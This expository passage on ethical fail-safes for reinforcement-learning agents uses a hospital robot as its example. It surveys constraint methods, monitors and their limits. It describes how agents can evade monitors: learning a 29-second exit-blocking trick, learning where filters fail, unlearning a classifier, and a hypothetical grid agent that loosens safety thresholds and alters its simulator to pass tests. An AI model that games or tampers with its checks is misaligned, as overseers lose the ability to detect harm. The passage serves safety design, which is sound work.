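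1. It measures the distance between the two orderings. If the distance is below a threshold, it simply follows the preferences.
2. If not, it works through the preference ordering until it finds a decision that is an acceptable compromise. A second threshold determines how far that decision may be from the ethical priorities.

The distance must compare the orderings that two CP-nets produce, because CP-nets with different statements can still rank everything the same way. Measuring this distance exactly is hard, so Rossi and Mattei's collaborators use an approximation, and *CPMetric* (2018) trains a neural network to estimate the distance.

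The first step can fail if the distance between the two orderings is simply the share of pairs they rank in opposite ways. Suppose there are ten waiting places, and the user's ordering puts the emergency exit first while the ethical ordering puts it last, but they agree on everything else. They disagree on 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%. With a threshold of 25%, the agent would conclude that the user's preferences were ethical enough and park at the exit. A better measure would give more weight to the top of the user's ordering, where the agent makes its choice.

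This design needs preferences and ethics in the same formal language. Rossi and Mattei ask what to do when one is a set of rules and the other is learned from data, but they leave the question open. An ethical fail-safe faces this problem because its ethics are explicit rules and its preferences are learned. A filter avoids much of the difficulty because it never puts ethics and preferences on a common scale. The monitor removes some actions and the preference model ranks the rest, so nobody has to assign a point value to an unblocked exit.

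### Learning the constraints from examples

The other design that Rossi and Mattei describe learns its ethical boundary. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, had an agent recommend films to users of different ages. A simulated parent first told the agent which of its recommendations were acceptable. The parent then left, and the agent went on learning from users' ratings. It chose the recommendation with the highest value of

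σ × expected rating + (1 − σ) × expected acceptability

These are the violations in 50,000 recommendations, after 100,000 randomly chosen training examples:

| Weight on ratings (σ) | Violations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 212 |
| 0.75 | about 2,417 |
| 1 | about 27,654 |

The agent learned the boundary very well from random examples. When it chose its own examples during training, it committed about 542 violations at σ = 0.25 instead of none, probably because it soon concentrated on films it expected the parent to accept and so saw too few forbidden ones. A hospital that collects examples only from a robot's normal rounds would have the same problem.

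The researchers repeated the experiment with dosing data for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They added an artificial rule that patients with two particular characteristics should receive none. At σ = 0.25, after 50,000 examples, the agent broke this rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions. An agent given the rule as a filter never broke it. In both experiments, the researchers used a written rule to generate the examples. Learning from examples makes sense when nobody can state the rule, but a hospital that can specify which patients should not receive warfarin should write that rule explicitly.

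### Switching between two policies

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) keeps the two sets of aims in separate policies. It uses Pac-Man, and Neufeld and her colleagues later took the "vegan" version of the game from this work.

One policy learned to score points and averaged about 1,676 points over 100 games. To train the other, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts and inferred a reward function from them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This second policy averaged about 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

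A third component, the orchestrator, selects which policy controls the next move. It learned to do this from a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weight λ on the constraint and 1 − λ on the points. For intermediate values of λ, it learned to use the points policy while the ghosts were dangerous and switch to the constraint policy as soon as any ghost became edible. The researchers combined whole policies instead of adding the rewards together before training so that anyone watching could see which policy was in control.

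The weight behaves like a switch, though. At λ = 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and at 0.22 it ate almost none. A rough calculation shows why. A ghost is worth 200 points, and the inferred penalty for eating one, after rescaling, is about 930. Eating stops paying when

λ × 930 > (1 − λ) × 200

which happens at λ ≈ 0.18. The real agent also took future rewards into account, so the threshold moved a little. A designer who turned λ down slightly to gain a few points might see no change for a long time, and then lose the constraint altogether.

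The demonstrations were also artificial. The researchers generated them with a program that they had penalised 1,000 points for each ghost, and replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. This tests whether an algorithm can recover a clear rule from slightly noisy behaviour. People demonstrating how to behave on a ward would disagree with one another, and their mistakes would be far from random.

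### Using what people normally do

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to spare designers even the task of collecting demonstrations. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so that ordinary records of people shopping, walking or driving can serve as a guide. Their program compares the agent's probability of taking an action with the probability that a person would take it in the same state:

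- If people almost never take the action and the agent takes it more often, the program subtracts a penalty.
- If people nearly always take the action and the agent takes it less often, the program adds a bonus.
- Otherwise, it leaves the reward alone.

The size of the adjustment depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose people who can either step over a baby or walk round it step over it 5% of the time. If the agent steps over it half the time, the divergence is about 0.83, but if it does so 10% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.02. The penalty therefore nearly disappears before the agent's behaviour matches people's, and a strong enough reward for the short cut could keep the agent stepping over the baby more often than people do.

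In the main experiment, a robot crosses a grid of 100 squares to fetch milk. There are 16 babies on the grid, five of them crying, and the robot's own reward depends only on speed. With shaping, the robot learned to go around the quiet babies. It also comforted more of the crying ones than the simulated people did, because it planned its whole route with them in mind. In a driving task, shaping greatly reduced the number of injured cats the car hit, without significantly changing the number of collisions. In another driving task, shaping led the car to rescue a larger number of confused elderly people from the road, but slightly reduced its ordinary reward.

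These "people" were programs that wandered at random and obeyed the researchers' ethical rules, usually with 95% probability. The experiments therefore tested the method only where its central assumption holds, and on the hospital's wards that assumption is partly false. Porters leave trolleys in front of exits, so shaping would reward the robot for doing the same. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's objection to deriving norms from behaviour fully applies here. The method would also penalise harmless things people never do, such as waiting under a table.

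### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the restraining bolts mentioned earlier, which are named after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. In this first version, the bolt gives the agent extra reward for satisfying a written norm. Unusually, the bolt can have sensors the agent lacks.

One example is a robot that serves a cocktail party. It can see tables, drinks and snacks, but it does not recognise individual guests or remember what they have had. Without the bolt, it learns to carry anything to anyone by the shortest route. The bolt requires that every guest get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. The bolt has access to each guest's identity, age and previous orders.

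The program turns the rule into an automaton, a diagram of stages, such as "Guest 1 has a drink but no snack", with arrows for the events that lead from one stage to the next. The bolt sends the robot the current stage but not the facts that determine it. The robot's surroundings look the same before and after it serves a guest, so without this signal it could not learn to act differently afterward. In a simulation with two guests, a robot that received the signal learned to follow the rule through ordinary training in about a minute.

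De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn the best policy for the combined rewards in this way, even without a description of how its sensors relate to the bolt's. They also fitted the same bolt to two different agents playing *Breakout*, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and both learned to clear the columns from left to right.

The best policy for the combined rewards may still break the rule if doing so earns more total reward, or if the robot can't do what the rule requires. The paper doesn't guarantee compliance during training or afterwards. The party guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seat must not receive wine. If the guests changed seats, it would presumably have to learn again, whereas a filter with the same sensors could check each guest's age when serving.

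It is hard to say which of these methods is best. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed this field in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that most researchers change the reward or the policy. Few teams used the same test, and they generally compared their system with one that had no ethics, which is a weak baseline.

### The same ideas in language models

Developers of language models arrived at similar methods. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers to fit a list of written principles, and developers train it on the revised versions. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles. Developers train the preference model, R, on these comparisons and on people's judgements of helpfulness, so R incorporates the written principles. A low score might mean that an answer is harmful or just unhelpful,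 and developers cannot tell which from the score alone.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, keep the ethical model and the preference model separate for longer. A language model grades each answer on simple statements, such as "the refusal is judgemental", and the training program adds a weighted sum of the grades to the preference score. This extends the penalty formula to several penalties and bonuses.

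Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University proposed in 2023, maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost. People rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness ratings and a cost model on the harmlessness ratings. A multiplier, λ, sets how heavily cost counts against reward and adjusts itself during training. But the cost model learned what harm is from people's ratings, so it is not a top-down ethical model, and nobody can read its norms.

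All three methods only shape the policy in advance. The most important later development for fail-safes was the addition of filters, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Training on principles is still useful, because a filter works much better when the policy rarely produces anything the filter has to block. Singh and colleagues' work in 2026 suggests that Safe RLHF limits the wrong quantity, because an average over conversations can look acceptable even when a few of them are very bad. Nobody has shown that their result, which comes from a survival game, also holds for chatbots.

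### When both checks miss the same violation

A robot with both models has two chances to avoid a violation. The preference model may score a violating action so low that the policy never proposes it. If the policy does propose it, the monitor may still flag it. The monitor adds less protection when the two models tend to fail in the same cases.

If each misses a share p of violations and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

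p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 5%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Per 10,000 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | about 73 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | about 263 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, more than ten times as many violations get past both as when their errors are independent. The monitor then misses about 53% of the violations that the preference model misses. A monitor that missed half of all violations, but independently of the preference model, would do better, letting 2.5% past the pair.

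This should influence which monitor the hospital buys. A manager who compares two monitors only by miss rate will choose the one that misses 5%, even if it uses the robot's own camera and started from the same pretrained network as the preference model. A monitor that uses a crude floor plan and a position sensor might add more protection. The separate sensors of a restraining bolt are attractive for the same reason, if designers use them in a monitor as well as in training.

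The designers can estimate the correlation between the two models' misses by staging violations and recording which model catches each. If each model misses 5% of 1,000 staged violations and the misses are independent, both models should miss the same violation in two or three cases. A count near 26 would indicate a correlation of about 0.5. The estimate covers only the kinds of violation that the designers thought to stage.

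### Training on the monitor's verdicts

Using the monitor for training too usually reduces violations, but it weakens the monitor as a separate check. Designers may be tempted to do it anyway because the monitor's outputs are readily available and they already trust them.

Suppose an untrained robot would commit 1,000 violations a year, and the monitor would flag 950 of them. The designers penalise every flagged violation during training, which removes 99% of them. The 50 violations the monitor misses remain, because the robot never receives a penalty for them.

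| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the monitor flags | 950 | about 10 |
| Violations it misses | 50 | 50 |
| Share it flags | 95% | about 16% |

The hospital is much safer, with about 60 violations a year instead of 1,000. But the monitor, though unchanged, now catches only one in six of them. If the designers saw ten flags and assumed the monitor still had its tested sensitivity of 95%, they would conclude that it was missing only half a violation a year, when it was actually missing about 50.

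The table also assumes that the robot stops committing flagged violations altogether. If some of them earned a high preference score, the robot may learn another version that the monitor misses, such as stopping just outside the area the floor plan marks as an emergency route. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the monitor's verdict as the measure. If 100 of the old violations change form in this way, the robot commits about 160 violations a year and the monitor flags 6% of them.

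The same thing can happen without any explicit penalty. If the robot keeps learning while a filter is active, it receives reward only for actions the filter allows, so the policy gradually learns where the filter fails. Designers can also leak the monitor's verdicts into training by repeatedly retraining the robot until it passes the monitor's test.

The obvious remedy is to train with one monitor and keep another, built from different data or sensors, that never influences training. Designers should also test agents with something other than the component used to train them. Singh and colleagues used one detector for both training and testing, which is reasonable in Craftax because the program reads the death of a cow directly from the game's state, but a hospital has no such record.

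### Is a good veto also a good objective?

One argument is that an ethical model should never be only a filter. To block the right actions, the model must recognise bad outcomes even in the strange situations that a capable policy might find. A model that can do this already represents what matters to us, so the designers should make it the robot's objective and discard the ratings. By the same reasoning, a model too unreliable to serve as the objective is also too unreliable to veto actions.

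The main reply is that recognising some violations requires much less than ranking all outcomes. A program with a floor plan can detect that the robot is blocking an exit without comparing the merits of the linen room and the charging dock. Even a complete set of verdicts contains less information than a ranking. For ten actions, there are 1,024 ways to divide them into flagged and unflagged, and 3,628,800 ways to put them in order. Under the three hospital norms, all unflagged actions are equal, including staying on the charger.

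Errors in the ethical model also do more damage when it serves as an objective than when it serves as a filter. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good and the model scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 on average, because choosing the highest score favours actions with large positive errors. With a filter, the preference model chooses the candidate, and if the two models' errors are independent, the ethical model is no more likely than usual to be wrong about that candidate.

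A monitor that vetoes actions is more likely to miss a violation when the policy can keep proposing alternatives. If the monitor blocks the robot's first choice, the policy proposes its second, then its third. Suppose 20 different violations all score higher than the best acceptable action, and the monitor misses each with an independent probability of 5%. The chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. A monitor that is accurate on single actions can therefore be a poor guard against a policy whose scores strongly favor violations. The designers could have the robot stop and call someone after several flags in a row, instead of letting it try more actions.

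So the argument fails for narrow norms with clear tests, such as the rule about exits, but it is much more persuasive for a broad norm such as "do no harm". To apply that norm, the monitor has to weigh the consequences of almost every action, including inaction, which is most of what an objective does.

### When the two models disagree

If the preference model gives an action a high score and the monitor flags it, the ratings may have left something out, as when the nurses' scores for speed did not account for the exit. The monitor may also be using incorrect facts, or the norm may lack an exception that everyone would accept. Or both models may be correct, one about what people prefer and the other about what is ethical, because people sometimes prefer what is wrong.

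The opposite disagreement, a low score without a flag, usually means only that people dislike something permissible, such as a robot that hums. Occasionally it means that raters have noticed a harm the norms don't cover.

Somebody should examine a sample of the flags that the preference model does not support, rather than ignore them all. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1% of flags were correct. Suppose the preference model gives low scores to half of all violations and to 5% of acceptable states, and that its errors are independent of the monitor's. If it gives a flagged state a low score, the chance that the flag is correct rises to about 9%. Otherwise, the chance falls to about 0.5%. It makes sense to deal with the 9% group first, but the 0.5% group contains every flagged violation that the ratings fail to capture, and the hospital bought the monitor to find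 those violations.

While the robot is running, the flag should override the learned preference as long as there is a harmless alternative, such as waiting in the linen room and losing a few points. Afterwards, people should settle the disagreement. A nurse can first say whether the robot was in an emergency route. If it was, whoever is responsible for fire safety can decide whether the norm needs an exception. The monitor can at least report which norm it applied, whereas Knoks and Slavkovik point out that an agent trained on feedback can give only the uninformative justification that it maximised the reward.

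The designers should not let the raters settle the dispute by voting, since their ratings are one side of it. The team whose delivery times would improve if the flag were removed should not decide either. Rossi and Mattei argue that the people and communities affected should also have a say, which in a hospital would include patients. Patients never rated the robot's deliveries, but they may need the exit.

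## What the monitor misses and why

A second monitor with different sensors catches some violations that the first misses, but it does not help if the norms leave out a harm or if neither monitor observes it. These gaps would remain even if every label were correct and the robot behaved the same on the ward as in tests. These gaps have five main causes.

| Cause | Example | Best available reply |
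|---|---|---|
| No norm covers the harm | The robot blocks an exit for 29 seconds at a time | Review unflagged behaviour and revise the norms |
| Only a comparison between runs shows the violation | One patient waits ten times as long as another with the same illness | Store records and compare them |
| The monitor cannot observe the relevant fact | Ten robots take turns blocking an exit | Monitor the exit as well as the robots |
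| No program can always decide the question | Will this software ever cause a crash? | Refuse whatever nobody has proved safe |
| Someone has changed the monitor | One edited line makes a helpful robot aggressive | Restrict access and stage test violations |

### The nearest unblocked option

Suppose the hospital forbids the robot to block a corridor for 30 seconds or more. The designers chose this limit so that the robot could stop to let a trolley pass. Standing in front of the exit earns the robot 10 points a minute, and standing in the linen room earns 5. If training penalises every flag, the robot may learn to stand in front of the exit for 29 seconds, move for one second and stop again. It would then earn about 9.7 points a minute and stand in front of the exit for 58 minutes of every hour without raising a flag.

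The monitor applied its norm correctly, because no single stop lasted 30 seconds. The fault is in the norm, which limits how long each stop can last, when the designers cared about whether people could get out.

If a rule forbids a system's highest-scoring option, and similar actions earn similar scores, the best remaining option is often one the rule only just permits, and it may do nearly as much harm. AI safety researchers often call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

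The designers can replace the limit with a running total, such as 60 seconds in any ten minutes, so that the robot can block the exit for at most six minutes an hour. They can also check for stops timed to avoid the limit by plotting the lengths of the robot's unflagged stops. Ordinary pauses for trolleys would vary in length, so a large cluster at 28 or 29 seconds would suggest that the policy had learned the limit.

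Patches like this work only for tricks that somebody has noticed or foreseen. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces outages but risks a catastrophic blackout. The agent also modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually rule out a failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to drafting a contract, where people also have to turn their aims into terms that somebody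 can apply.

### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that leaving something people value out of a robot's objective can do arbitrarily large harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as the world allows.

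Suppose resources limit a robot's delivery speed x and patient safety y to x + y ≤ 10. People value the result at 4√x + y, so extra speed matters less the faster the robot already is. The robot's objective includes only speed.

| Speed (x) | Safety (y) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 16 | −6 | 10 |
| 100 | −90 | −50 |

More speed raises the total at first, but after the peak at 14 the robot keeps sacrificing safety for gains that people value less and less. The total then falls, and it can keep falling without limit if safety has no lower bound.

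The general theorem concerns the states that are both possible and worth at least some amount u. Suppose that for every u these states form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Then pursuing any objective that omits an attribute eventually pushes the value down to u or below, however low u is, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least some incomplete objectives. In plainer terms, the result needs four conditions:

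- People always want more of every attribute, and resources are limited.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.
- The robot keeps going until its score is as high as the world permits.

In this model, a norm sets a minimum for one attribute. If a norm keeps safety from falling below 1, the robot in the table can't raise its speed above 9, where the value is 13. But the problem returns if even one omitted attribute has no minimum. If the hospital also cares about patients' sleep and no norm limits noise, the robot can keep trading sleep for speed.

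The theorem's implications are less clear for a filter that never influenced the robot's training. The theorem describes a process that keeps raising its score within whatever limits it meets, and a fixed policy that has never received a flag doesn't do this. Its training never exposed it to the 30-second limit, so it tries to stand at the exit for an hour and the monitor catches it. It may still do harm that no norm lists, but because it learned from incomplete ratings, not because it adapted to gaps in the filter.

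This protection disappears if any part of the robot searches for high-scoring actions that the filter permits. A planner with access to the norms could work out the 29-second trick without any training. So designers have to keep the monitor out of training and also check that nothing in the finished system searches for ways round it.

Marklund and colleagues leave a similar question open. Their theorem covers agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes, but many deployed systems have frozen parameters and do not explicitly maximise anything. Some researchers worry that these systems may still behave as if they did. For an agent that does maximise such a score, the theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the designers' wishes a safe score must contain:

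information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D, measured in bits, grows with the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent with an arbitrary objective would achieve. If D is 2.3 bits and p is one in a billion, a safe score needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. If p is one in a million billion, it needs about 290 terabytes.

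An outcome in this theorem can be a full record of everything the agent will observe, so p may well be tiny. But the theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Written norms are useful because this assumption is false. For example, "Never block an exit" rules out a vast number of outcomes in four words. Marklund and colleagues consider groups of outcomes that share a value and argue that the bound stays just as large, but their argument covers only the extreme case in which either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a score alone than against adding norms to the score.

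Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is hard because designers would have to protect things they have not thought of. The other is for people to update the objective regularly to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the model, this works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. A hospital could do something similar by reviewing the robot's unflagged behaviour every few weeks and revising the norms.

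### Rules about more than one run

A monitor usually judges one run at a time, such as a single delivery from start to finish. Computer scientists classify rules by what it takes to prove a violation:

- A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run breaks it, a finite part of the record proves this, and nothing that happens later can undo it.
- A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite record can prove a violation, because the good thing might still happen.
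- A hyperproperty is a rule about a set of runs. It can compare runs with one another, so a set may break the rule even if each run looks fine by itself.

| Norm | Kind of rule | Proof of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Never injure a patient | Safety | One record, up to the injury |
| Eventually help every patient who asks | Liveness | None at any finite time |
| Treat equal patients equally | Hyperproperty | At least two records |

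A monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties, because it needs a definite moment at which to act. Designers can turn "eventually help" into a safety property by adding a deadline, as with the duty to report a fall, but this changes the norm. With a ten-minute deadline, the monitor accepts a robot that makes every patient wait nine minutes, and flags one that stops to help somebody else and so arrives after eleven.

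The norm about equal treatment needs a different approach. For any two deliveries r and s, the designers might require:

if need(r) = need(s), then |wait(r) − wait(s)| ≤ 5 minutes

Suppose one patient waits 2 minutes for a painkiller and another, who needs it just as much, waits 20. If the deadline is 30 minutes, a monitor that checks each delivery separately passes both. A monitor that stores past deliveries can flag the second patient's wait as soon as it exceeds 7 minutes. In effect, it treats the whole year as one long run, which makes the comparison an ordinary safety property.

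A stored record doesn't help if it contains no comparable patient. The designers could then run two copies of the robot in a simulator, changing only the patient's name or room between them. They would still have to decide which differences between patients justify different treatment, because the formula takes need(r) as given.

Rules about averages are harder to check, because chance alone can produce a gap between groups. Suppose waiting times have a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and the average differs by 2 minutes between two groups of 100 patients. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, which chance could fairly easily produce. With 400 patients in each group, it would be about 3.5 standard errors and hard to dismiss. A monitor might therefore need hundreds of deliveries before a flag was justified, and by then many patients would have waited too long.

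### Harm that the monitor cannot observe

Some norms depend on why an agent acts. A robot that stops at the exit because a trolley is in its way may produce the same position readings as one that stops there to be first in line for the next job. Arnold and Scheutz similarly worry that a robot could use good manners to earn some other reward.

Designers can sometimes test for a reason by removing it. If a copy of the robot still stops at the exit in a simulation without the trolley, the trolley was probably not the only reason. Norms about conduct are usually easier to write than norms about reasons. A limit of 60 seconds stopped at the exit in ten minutes applies to the robot whatever its reasons, although it will sometimes flag a robot that had no choice.

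Harm that builds up slowly is difficult to detect because each step is acceptable on its own. Suppose a norm allows up to 1 gram of a drug per delivery, and the safe limit for a day is 4 grams. Six deliveries of 1 gram in one day would all pass, and the patient would receive 6 grams. The monitor can prevent this by keeping a running total for each patient, provided somebody has specified which quantity to add up.

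A monitor can also miss slow harm if it compares the present only with the recent past. Suppose it flags any week in which average waiting times rise by more than 1%. If they rise by 0.9% every week, they will be about 59% longer after a year, and the monitor will not have flagged any of those weeks. Comparing each week with a fixed starting point would solve this.

Often nobody knows what to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss recommendation systems, which rank posts and videos by measures such as clicks and viewing time. They say this contributes to misinformation, addiction and polarisation, and that community well-being is extremely hard to measure. A monitor that judged each recommended video separately might find nothing to flag. The best available response is for people to study the effects on users from time to time, but this is much too slow to serve as an alarm.

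Several systems can also cause harm together when none of them breaks a rule. If the hospital buys ten robots and allows each one 60 seconds at the exit in any ten minutes, they can take turns blocking it continuously without any of their monitors raising a flag. A sensor at the exit could apply a rule about the exit itself, such as "clear for at least nine minutes in every ten". The designers would then have to decide which robot must leave when the sensor raises a flag. This is manageable if the hospital controls all ten robots, but much harder if they belong to companies that do not share data.

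### What no program can decide

A monitor cannot answer some questions even if it has all the facts. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a robot that must judge an engineer with a criminal past. She has written control software for a railway switch, handed over the source code and promised that the program always finishes quickly. The robot should detain her if any input would make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise.

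The proof that no program can always get this right relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Take any program B with a fixed input. The engineer could write switch software that, given an input of length n, simulates the first n steps of B and sends the trolley towards the workers only if B stops within those steps. Every run of the switch software is short, but some input sends the trolley towards the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could judge all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

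Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a person could do better. They also allow that such cases may be rare and artificial.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to argue that nobody can guarantee control of a machine far more intelligent than people. It describes a program that runs some other program to its end and then harms people. This program does harm if and only if the other program stops, so no checker can decide for every program whether running it will harm anyone. The paper defines containment as allowing a program to run if and only if it is harmless, and concludes that no program can achieve this.

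*On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. No checker works for all of them, but one may still work for the programs a hospital uses. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar point in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), saying that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

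Both proofs also concern a checker that always answers and never wrongly allows or refuses a program. A monitor that is permitted to refuse some harmless programs avoids part of the problem. For example, it could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, allow the program if it finds one, and refuse it otherwise. If its proofs are sound and its description of harm is right, it never allows a harmful program. However much it improves, though, it will still have to refuse some harmless ones.

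Refusing whatever hasn't been proven safe works only if refusing does no harm. In the railway case, the robot can keep the software away from the switch until somebody proves it sound, but it would be wrong to detain an innocent engineer in the meantime. The hospital also needs a monitor that can prove most harmless programs safe, or the monitor will refuse nearly everything.

Suppliers can make this easier. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of autonomous machines provide a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. A program can check a finished proof step by step, even though no program can find a proof in every case.

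A fail-safe doesn't need to predict everything a program will ever do. Engineers could fit the railway switch with a device that checks each software request against a list of closed tracks and blocks any that would send a trolley onto one. Prediction is necessary if a harmless-looking action can make later harm unavoidable, as in the corridor with the hospital bed. But the model of that corridor is finite and small enough for a program to search completely.

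Alfonseca and colleagues would reply that such restrictions suit train scheduling but not a superintelligent machine, which would need to run any program and respond to the whole state of the world. They are probably right that nobody could list every dangerous request such a machine might make. Their argument is much weaker against a monitor for a delivery robot, which has a few motors and a drawer.

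In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee that a machine that infers its moral principles from examples will always reach a decision, and that such a machine therefore cannot be a moral agent. A fail-safe does not need to be a moral agent. Its designers can guarantee a decision by setting a time limit after which it takes a default action, though that action may be a bad one.

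### Tampering with the ethical model

A monitor may also miss violations because somebody has changed it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how small such a change can be. They used the robot that pointed people to the right response button, with a second robot playing the person. They made the helpful robot competitive by changing a single line of code, so that it went to the rewarded button itself and ignored what the other robot was trying to do. Another change to the same line made it aggressive, so that it pointed to the wrong button whenever the other robot approached the right one and did nothing if the other robot was already making a mistake.

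The other robot always followed the pointing, which a suspicious person might not do, so the experiment shows how easily a programmer can reverse an ethical robot's aims but not how often the robot would succeed in harming people. The ease of reversal is also a reason to prefer monitors that only flag or veto actions. If someone reversed a norm in the delivery robot's monitor, the monitor might ignore a blocked exit or stop the robot in a bad place, but it could not search for the action that would hurt a patient most and carry it out.

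Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubt that this would deter determined hackers or unethical designers, and call for regulation and laws. A server can confirm that the rules match an approved copy, but this gives no protection if the people who approve the copy want to misuse the robot.

The monitored system may also damage the monitor without anyone intending it. Arnold and Scheutz describe a self-driving car that slows down whenever its classifier recognises pedestrians waiting at a junction. If the car keeps learning and earns more reward for arriving sooner, it may "unlearn" the classifier. The rule about pedestrians remains, but the car no longer recognises the people it applies to, so it speeds through the junction. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that a system should have no authority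 to revise its principles or how it interprets them. In the hospital, the robot's training must therefore not be able to alter the monitor's classifiers, thresholds or floor plan, even if the norms stay the same.

Authorised staff can weaken a monitor too. A technician who is tired of false alarms might raise a threshold and forget to lower it again. Englert and colleagues recommend that autonomous machines keep a log that anyone can read, with an unforgeable digital signature on every entry and change. If the hospital recorded changes to the monitor this way, the log would show who raised the threshold and when, but the change could go unnoticed until somebody read the log.

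A disabled monitor and a well-behaved robot both produce an empty record of flags, so the hospital cannot tell from that record whether the monitor is working. It can test the monitor by staging a violation. Once a week, at an unannounced time, a porter could push the robot in front of an emergency exit, leave it there for longer than the norm allows and check that the ward desk receives a flag.
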